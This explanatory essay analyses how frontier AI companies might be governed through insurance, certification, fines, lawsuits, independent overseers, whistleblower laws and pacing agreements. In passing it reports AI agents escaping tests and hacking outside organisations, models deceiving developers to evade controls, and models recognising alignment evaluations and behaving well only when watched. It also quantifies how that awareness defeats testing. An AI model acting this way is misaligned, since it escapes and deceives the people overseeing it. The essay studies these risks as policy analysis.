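AI companies may be unable to buy full insurance cover at any price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident.

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a system in which each plant's operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and the government backs both. A group of insurers and AI researchers has outlined a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

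The shared fund would give rivals a reason to watch one another. If five developers split a $20 billion fund equally, a catastrophe at one of them would cost each of the others $4 billion. But the fund would cover only about 2% of a $1 trillion loss. The nuclear law also caps what operators owe in total, which weakens deterrence for the largest accidents.

CSIS adds that nuclear reactors are easier to insure than AI models. The United States has about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while thousands of businesses may depend on a single AI model. Insurers also don't necessarily supervise the companies they cover. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, made shallow demands for security and reimbursed customers for ransoms paid to hackers, which may have encouraged more attacks. To supervise its customers, an AI insurer would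 need access to their systems and a reason to turn away risky ones.

### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would reduce what companies might have to pay if they accept outside supervision, whereas the other proposals would increase it. The government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers met them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

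Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and wants private bodies to compete by trying different standards and methods. They would oversee whole companies, including models kept for internal use, because definitions based on a single model go out of date quickly.

The offer attracts companies only if they fear lawsuits. A developer that expected to lose $60 million a year in misuse cases would join if certification cost $40 million. It would stay out if its expected loss were only $10 million because victims could rarely prove causation. Ball's plan therefore needs effective liability law as much as Weil's does.

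A weak certifier would be worse than none, because its customers would have less reason to fear liability and no new reason to be careful. Companies might also choose the certifier with the loosest requirements, much as banks once shopped among credit-rating agencies for the best rating. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to notice that a certifier was too lenient, perhaps before any accident revealed it. The liability protection would at least not cover agents that escape on their own, as OpenAI's did, because no user misused them.

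American states have begun to try milder versions. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verification bodies in a pilot starting in July 2027. A certified company can use its certificate as evidence in court, but victims can still sue. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a certified company was not liable for the harms its certificate covered, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of deliberate misconduct, lies to the certifier or hidden risks. The bill would also bar the certifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check. CSIS recommends this approach, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it, sponsored the CSIS report and has employed Ball as a fellow.

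### The EU's fines and the research exemption

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone suffers harm, which avoids both the judgment-proof problem and most of the difficulty of proving causation. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

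For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the company has a 20% chance of being fined that amount, the expected fine is €300 million. This is roughly three times what the judgment-proof company expected to pay in damages each year, and it is enough to make a €200 million safety measure worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the 20% chance of a fine. With a 5% chance of a fine at half the maximum, the expected fine is €37.5 million. The EU's enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, so companies may doubt that it can pursue many cases. The maximum also stays the same however dangerous the violation is. A company that expected a lead over its rivals to be worth €1 billion would still break the rule if the expected fine were €300 million.

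The test cases are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both voluntarily gave the Commission documents after their agents hacked outside organisations in the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the EU wants to know whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January.

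Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, its yearly turnover would be about $33 billion, and the largest possible fine would be about $1 billion.

The companies may avoid a fine because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to the summer's tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether it covers a test that reaches the real world by accident.

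The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has also argued that the law could apply once a developer deploys a system internally. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks judging case by case leaves too much uncertainty. He wants lawmakers to update the Act if the exemption turns out to be broad.

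In the worked example, a 50% chance that the exemption applied would halve the expected fine to €150 million. The gap matters even more for the worst dangers, because a company that used unreleased models to automate its own research could come close to an intelligence recursion without selling them. On a broad reading of the exemption, the EU could not fine the company for those risks.

Lawyers also disagree about what the Commission can do besides fine providers. The Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that fines are the most the Commission can impose. His doubt about whether a restriction would work is harder to answer, since people in Europe might still reach the model online.

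### Fines and lawsuits in the United States

Fines in American state laws are much smaller. California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York's legislature had planned maximum fines of $10 million for a company's first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut both by nine-tenths, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois adopted the lower figures in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York and Illinois will begin enforcing their laws in January 2027.

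| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine for one violation, at a 20% chance and a turnover of 50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| California | $1 million | $200,000 |

All three state laws apply in full only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. A fine this small can still hurt a company's reputation, and an investigation may uncover evidence that victims can use in other cases. But according to Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws do not let private citizens sue to enforce them. In each of those states, only the attorney general can therefore decide whether to seek a fine.

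Private groups and states have therefore turned to older laws. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for a court order to halt further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits argue that the companies are violating California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Some of these companies also face an antitrust suit over their support for slowing AI down.

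A court order to stop would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it would take effect before the harm and would not depend on what a company can pay. But it would go far beyond what judges normally order. A judge would have to weigh the risks and benefits of a whole industry without an AI statute to apply, and a California order could leave foreign competitors free to continue. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, because California's unfair-competition law requires this of private plaintiffs.

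Lawsuits over the dangers of AI rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cites the company's warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Such statements help show that the companies knew of the danger. If they lead to defeat in court, however, other executives will learn to keep their estimates private. Securities law limits this effect for companies that sell shares to the public, because it requires them to disclose serious risks to investors.

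State governments have asked for similar orders against OpenAI alone. Florida sued the company in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, seeking fines and a ban on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that such AI is aligned with human values.

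After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause came a few months after its agents hacked Hugging Face, so the lawsuit may not have prompted it. If the lawsuit did prompt it, Florida obtained a temporary halt without winning a ruling, and long before it could have collected damages.

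## Oversight of AI companies by many independent parties

A fine or a lawsuit can deter an AI company only if someone outside the company finds out what it did. Six kinds of overseer can get at some of the evidence:

| Overseer | What they can see | Whom they tell | What they can compel | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Models that companies hand over, often before release | The company, other officials, sometimes the public | Little, unless a law backs them | Taxpayers |
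| Private auditors | Whatever a contract or law opens to them | The company, and a regulator if the law says so | Nothing directly, but they can refuse to give a clean report | Usually the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, staff and daily work | The agency or firm that sent them | Depends on who sent them | That agency or firm |
| Whistleblowers | Their own work and their colleagues' | Managers, regulators, journalists | Nothing | The company, until they leave |
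| Officials who receive incident reports | What companies tell them | Other agencies, and the public in summary | Reports, with penalties for silence | Taxpayers |
| Civil society groups | Published documents and released models | The public, lawmakers, courts | Nothing, except through a lawsuit | Donors and members |

### Evaluators, auditors and watchdogs

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, have mostly relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing. But a government can also pressure companies to cooperate. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The Center for American Progress argues that this turned a voluntary testing scheme into de facto licensing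 that the president runs in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Such a scheme is hard for companies to refuse, but its secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the government's reasons.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors have an obvious reason to please a company that chooses and pays them.

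The best evidence of how much auditors' independence matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The reforms were introduced together, so nobody knows which had the most effect. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

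Evaluators embedded in AI companies can see what other outsiders cannot, such as an unreleased model doing a growing share of a company's own research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Bank supervision illustrates this risk. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed inside Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. She said the Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding, which the Fed denied.

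Civil society groups have less access but can speak freely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's published safety framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The group could make its case because the framework was public, but it had no power to demand the internal records that might have settled the dispute.

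A company can also set up its own outside overseer. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. A founding member of the board defends the approach in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The essay proposes similar bodies for AI, with money from an industry-wide fund and a mandate to act before harm occurs. They would need far more access than Meta's board has, because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model the way they can read a post.

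### What independence buys

In the earlier example, five overseers with a 30% chance each caught 83% of violations if they worked independently, but they would catch only 30% if they all relied on the same company-supplied evidence. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between. Suppose overseers have separate evidence about half of all violations, and for the other half they all depend on what the company gives them:

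| Number of overseers | Separate evidence for every violation | Separate evidence for half | Same evidence for every violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% | 30% |

The middle column never rises above 65%, however many overseers there are. Three overseers with fully separate evidence therefore do better than a hundred who depend on the company half the time. A government that has hired three auditors would often gain more by giving one of them direct access to the company's logs than by hiring a fourth to read the same safety report.

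Whistleblowers and victims are also very important because their evidence does not pass through the company's management. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could examine its own systems without asking OpenAI for anything.

More overseers also raise more false alarms. If each of five has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a careful company, the chance of at least one false accusation is 23%. Requiring two overseers to agree cuts that to 2%, but the group then catches only 47% of real violations. A sensible rule would let one alarm open an investigation and require a second, independent alarm before anyone orders a long halt.

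### Why people who see a violation may not report it

The calculation so far assumes that anyone who notices a violation speaks up. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a situation in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts has to give something up, so each person would rather leave it to someone else.

Suppose n employees all know about a concealed safety failure. Each values its exposure at b, and reporting it costs the person who does so c. An employee who reports gets b − c for certain. If each of the others stays silent with probability x, an employee who also stays silent gets b unless all the others do the same, so silence is worth b(1 − xⁿ⁻¹). The two choices are equally good when xⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and the chance that nobody reports is then

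xⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If reporting costs a fifth of its benefit, the results are:

| Employees who know | Chance that a given employee reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

People in experiments behave somewhat better than Diekmann's theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But in large groups they volunteered more than it predicts, so cases where nobody volunteered became less common as groups grew. The subjects were risking small sums of money, whereas an employee who reports an AI company may be risking a career and friendships with colleagues.

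Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

In Diekmann's model, whether anyone reports depends heavily on how much reporting harms the person who does it. With ten observers, the chance that nobody reports is 46% if that harm is half the benefit of reporting and 4% if it is a twentieth. Legal protection against dismissal and secure anonymous channels both reduce the harm.

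A reward can fully compensate whistleblowers for what they lose by reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A similar programme would do little under California's AI law, where 30% of the maximum fine is $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Under the EU's rules, 10% of a €1.5 billion fine would be €150 million. Payments that large would probably attract weak claims as well as good ones, and someone would have to sort through them.

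Assigning the duty to report to one person removes the dilemma. If a company's head of safety has to report a serious incident within three days and faces a penalty for silence, she cannot wait for a colleague to do it. But the company then knows exactly whom to pressure, so this remedy works best alongside protection for everyone else.

### Laws on whistleblowing and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines several of these remedies. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on the company's response to whoever made the report. These protections do not cover contractors, or an engineer in another department who notices a danger, although California's general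 whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines between two and fifteen days depending on the harm. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

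The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. A model's escape from a test might therefore go unreported if it hurt nobody. Reports of near misses like this are often the most useful, because they show officials what could go wrong while there is still time to prevent it. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers.

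Officials can also receive more reports than they can investigate. If an office gets 500 a year and can investigate only 50, 90% go uninvestigated. Companies could then obey the law fully and still face little scrutiny.

### When many people contribute to one failure

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Arizona's oversight of the tests was also inadequate. A few days before the crash, an Uber manager had warned executives and lawyers by email that the cars were having too many accidents.

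Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This is an example of the problem of many hands, because engineers, managers and state officials had all helped to make the crash possible.

Advanced AI could spread responsibility even more widely. One team trains a model, another builds the test environment, a third decides to switch off the safeguards for a test, and an outside company runs the servers. Each may believe that someone else has checked the whole arrangement.

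A company could have one senior executive sign for each major release or dangerous test, much as American law makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts. But a clear duty can make someone easy to blame for the consequences of other people's decisions, as happened to the driver in the Uber case, whose duty was to watch the road. The executive who signs should therefore be able to stop the project and see the warnings junior staff have raised.

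### What outside testing can and cannot find

Outside testers find flaws that companies miss. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of manipulating the agent could take control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Both groups had unusually deep access because OpenAI wanted their help, so these results are weak evidence of what testers would find at a company that was trying to hide something.

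Testing whether a model would misbehave of its own accord is harder, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect an evaluation, and never when it does. Testers who ran 100 unsuspected trials would almost certainly catch it. If the model suspected 96 of the 100, only the other four could reveal the misbehavior, and the chance of catching it would be 34%. At that rate of suspicion, the testers would need about 1,100 trials for a 99% chance.

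This is a worst case, since a model may wonder whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and may behave the same way whatever it believes. But a clean test result no longer distinguishes well between a safe model and one that behaves well only when it suspects it is being watched. Hiring more testers would not solve the problem if they all used similar artificial scenarios, because the model could recognise all of those scenarios. Ordinary use is harder for the model to dismiss as a test, and an embedded evaluator is well placed to collect evidence from it.

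### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress put forward three major proposals for overseeing frontier AI in late 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who does the checking:

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders, with no binding federal safety standards |
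| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, emergency orders and limits on the pace of development |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, and Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, a developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary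 finding and for 90 days on a full one.

That gives the verifier an assigned duty, which is the remedy for the volunteer's dilemma. Three days could still be a long time, because if automated research ran at 100 times the normal pace, the company could do ten months of ordinary research before the Secretary was notified. The July bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. The verifiers' evidence would come largely from the developers, so a separate channel for insiders would be especially valuable.

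In September, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Requiring approval before release puts the burden on the developer, since a model stays off the market until someone has checked it. But a company that used its best model only for its own research might never need that approval.

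The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would close that gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require them to maintain meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill is also the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency powers would be available almost immediately.

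Supporters of private verifiers think competition will produce better tests than a government agency could. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill as a way to build a competitive market. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares the verifiers' work to crash-testing a car rather than to auditing whether a company kept its promises.

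But the market would be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. A verifier that served all five equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left over a harsh report. If the regulator assigned verifiers and paid them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, they would face much less pressure to soften their reports.

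The institute also points out that a rule requiring government testing before release can work only as well as CAISI's capacity allows. If companies submitted three models a month and the agency could test two, twelve models would be waiting after a year, and officials would face heavy pressure to approve some of them with little scrutiny.

### One regulator or several

Each of these systems must define whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers, identified by something like their yearly research spending, rather than to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Their main example against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in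 a California bill from that year. Lawmakers using such a threshold would also have to decide whether failed training runs count towards the total, and how to treat a model whose design came from another AI.

Regulating the company avoids many of these puzzles. It also lets overseers examine dangers that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or careless handling of secret algorithms. But it can miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps with a stolen model or a much more efficient method. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by regulating both models and companies. It places basic duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and heavier duties on the companies that spend the most. A small company that trained a dangerous model below that threshold would still have neither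 set of duties.

People also disagree about how many authorities should share the work. A single regulator can gather scarce experts in one place and give companies one set of definitions. It is also a single target for lobbying, and a president who wants a lenient regulator can appoint one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) made a version of this argument about the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for a federal minimum that would leave such laws in place, along with mandatory independent audits.

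*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, goes further and proposes that everyone affected by AI should have a part in governing it. It argues that top-down regulation is poorly suited to a technology likely to change everyone's life. The argument is most convincing for questions of value, such as how much risk people should accept in return for better medicine. But a public assembly could not easily judge a secret security flaw or decide overnight whether to halt a model.

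Adding a second enforcement authority can stop more violations than adding overseers. Suppose five independent overseers together catch 83% of violations, but only one official can order a halt, and that official acts on 60% of justified warnings. This system stops half of all violations. Doubling the number of overseers to ten raises that share only to 58%. Adding a second authority that decides independently and is equally likely to act raises it to 70%. State attorneys general who could take a verifier's findings to court would be one such authority, if they received the findings directly rather than through the federal government.

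## Agreements among rival AI companies to limit themselves

AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for Congress or a treaty. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and are urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. A company that holds back while others continue loses customers and staff, and dangerous models may arrive almost as soon anyway.

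### Why a company may not hold back alone

Suppose two companies decide each month whether to keep to a limit on their models, with these payoffs:

| | Its rival keeps to the limit | Its rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps to the limit | 3 | 0 |
| The company breaks it | 5 | 1 |

In any single month this is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both companies break the limit and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had kept it.

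A conditional promise can change this. Each company announces that it will keep to the limit for as long as the other does. Let T be the payoff from cheating a cooperative rival, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when neither does. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. Cooperating brings R every month, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later month, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

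δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a company cooperates if it values next month at least half as much as this one. If the payoff from cheating, T, is 50 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.96.

This assumes that the rival notices within a month. If it needs L months, the cheat collects T in each of them, and δ multiplied by itself L times has to reach the same threshold. For a patient company with a δ of 0.99, the results are:

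| Monthly payoff from cheating (T) | Minimum weight on the future (δ), if discovery takes one month | Longest delay before discovery that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 68 months |
| 10 | 0.78 | 25 months |
| 20 | 0.89 | 11 months |
| 50 | 0.96 | 4 months |

Companies can shorten the delay by testing one another's models, hosting embedded evaluators or publishing measurements of their progress. This openness matters most when the prize is large.

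The formula also holds only if the cheated company can still retaliate. If the rival can never catch up and cheating brings 50 every month forever, cheating is worth 50/(1 − δ) and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ), so a company will cheat however patient it is. Companies are therefore most likely to keep to a limit that applies well before anyone could gain a decisive lead, while the advantage from cheating is still modest and reversible.

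Fear of an accident can help companies keep to the limit. If crossing it carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 400, the expected prize falls from 50 to 10, and the threshold drops from 0.96 to 0.78. But a judgment-proof company would count only part of the harm.

Retaliation is an awkward way to punish a breach of such an agreement because it means racing again. A false alarm could also end an agreement that everyone was keeping. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the agreement would have only a 54% chance of surviving its first year. It would last longer if companies responded to a suspected breach by suspending the agreement briefly instead of returning to racing permanently.

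### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

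Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used that time to make AI systems more reliable.

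In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed putting speed limits into law to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. If a company finished a frontier model every 90 days and the wait stopped all its work, progress would slow by about 13%. The actual slowdown should be smaller, since researchers can keep using the older models.

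Amodei thinks such steps can spread without an agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the payoff table, this raises the value of holding back alone. If that value rose from 0 to 1.5, a company would keep to the limit even while its rival broke it. But the rival would still get 5 by racing, so good publicity might restrain only one of the companies. The evidence for this effect also comes from Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting.

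OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

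That sentence is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, but the rest of the plan depends on its rivals. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants shared rules that do not leave cautious companies behind.

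### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies that agree to a shared limit need something to measure, and Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

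Developers measure a model's pretraining loss after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models have gone below 0.8. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear in that range.

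He expects more such abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Pachocki thought one of the main tools for catching misbehaviour was becoming less effective.

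Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because it falls whether a model improves through more chips or better pretraining methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, though. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,500. If one divides the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,500, their scores are 0.75 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies also measure loss on different texts, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily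 make a shared set of texts (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### Kaplan's reply

OpenAI had disclosed something valuable to competitors, and Anthropic responded in kind within two weeks. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. This is a small example of the reciprocity that repeated games reward. But Kaplan also argued that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

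A limit on loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

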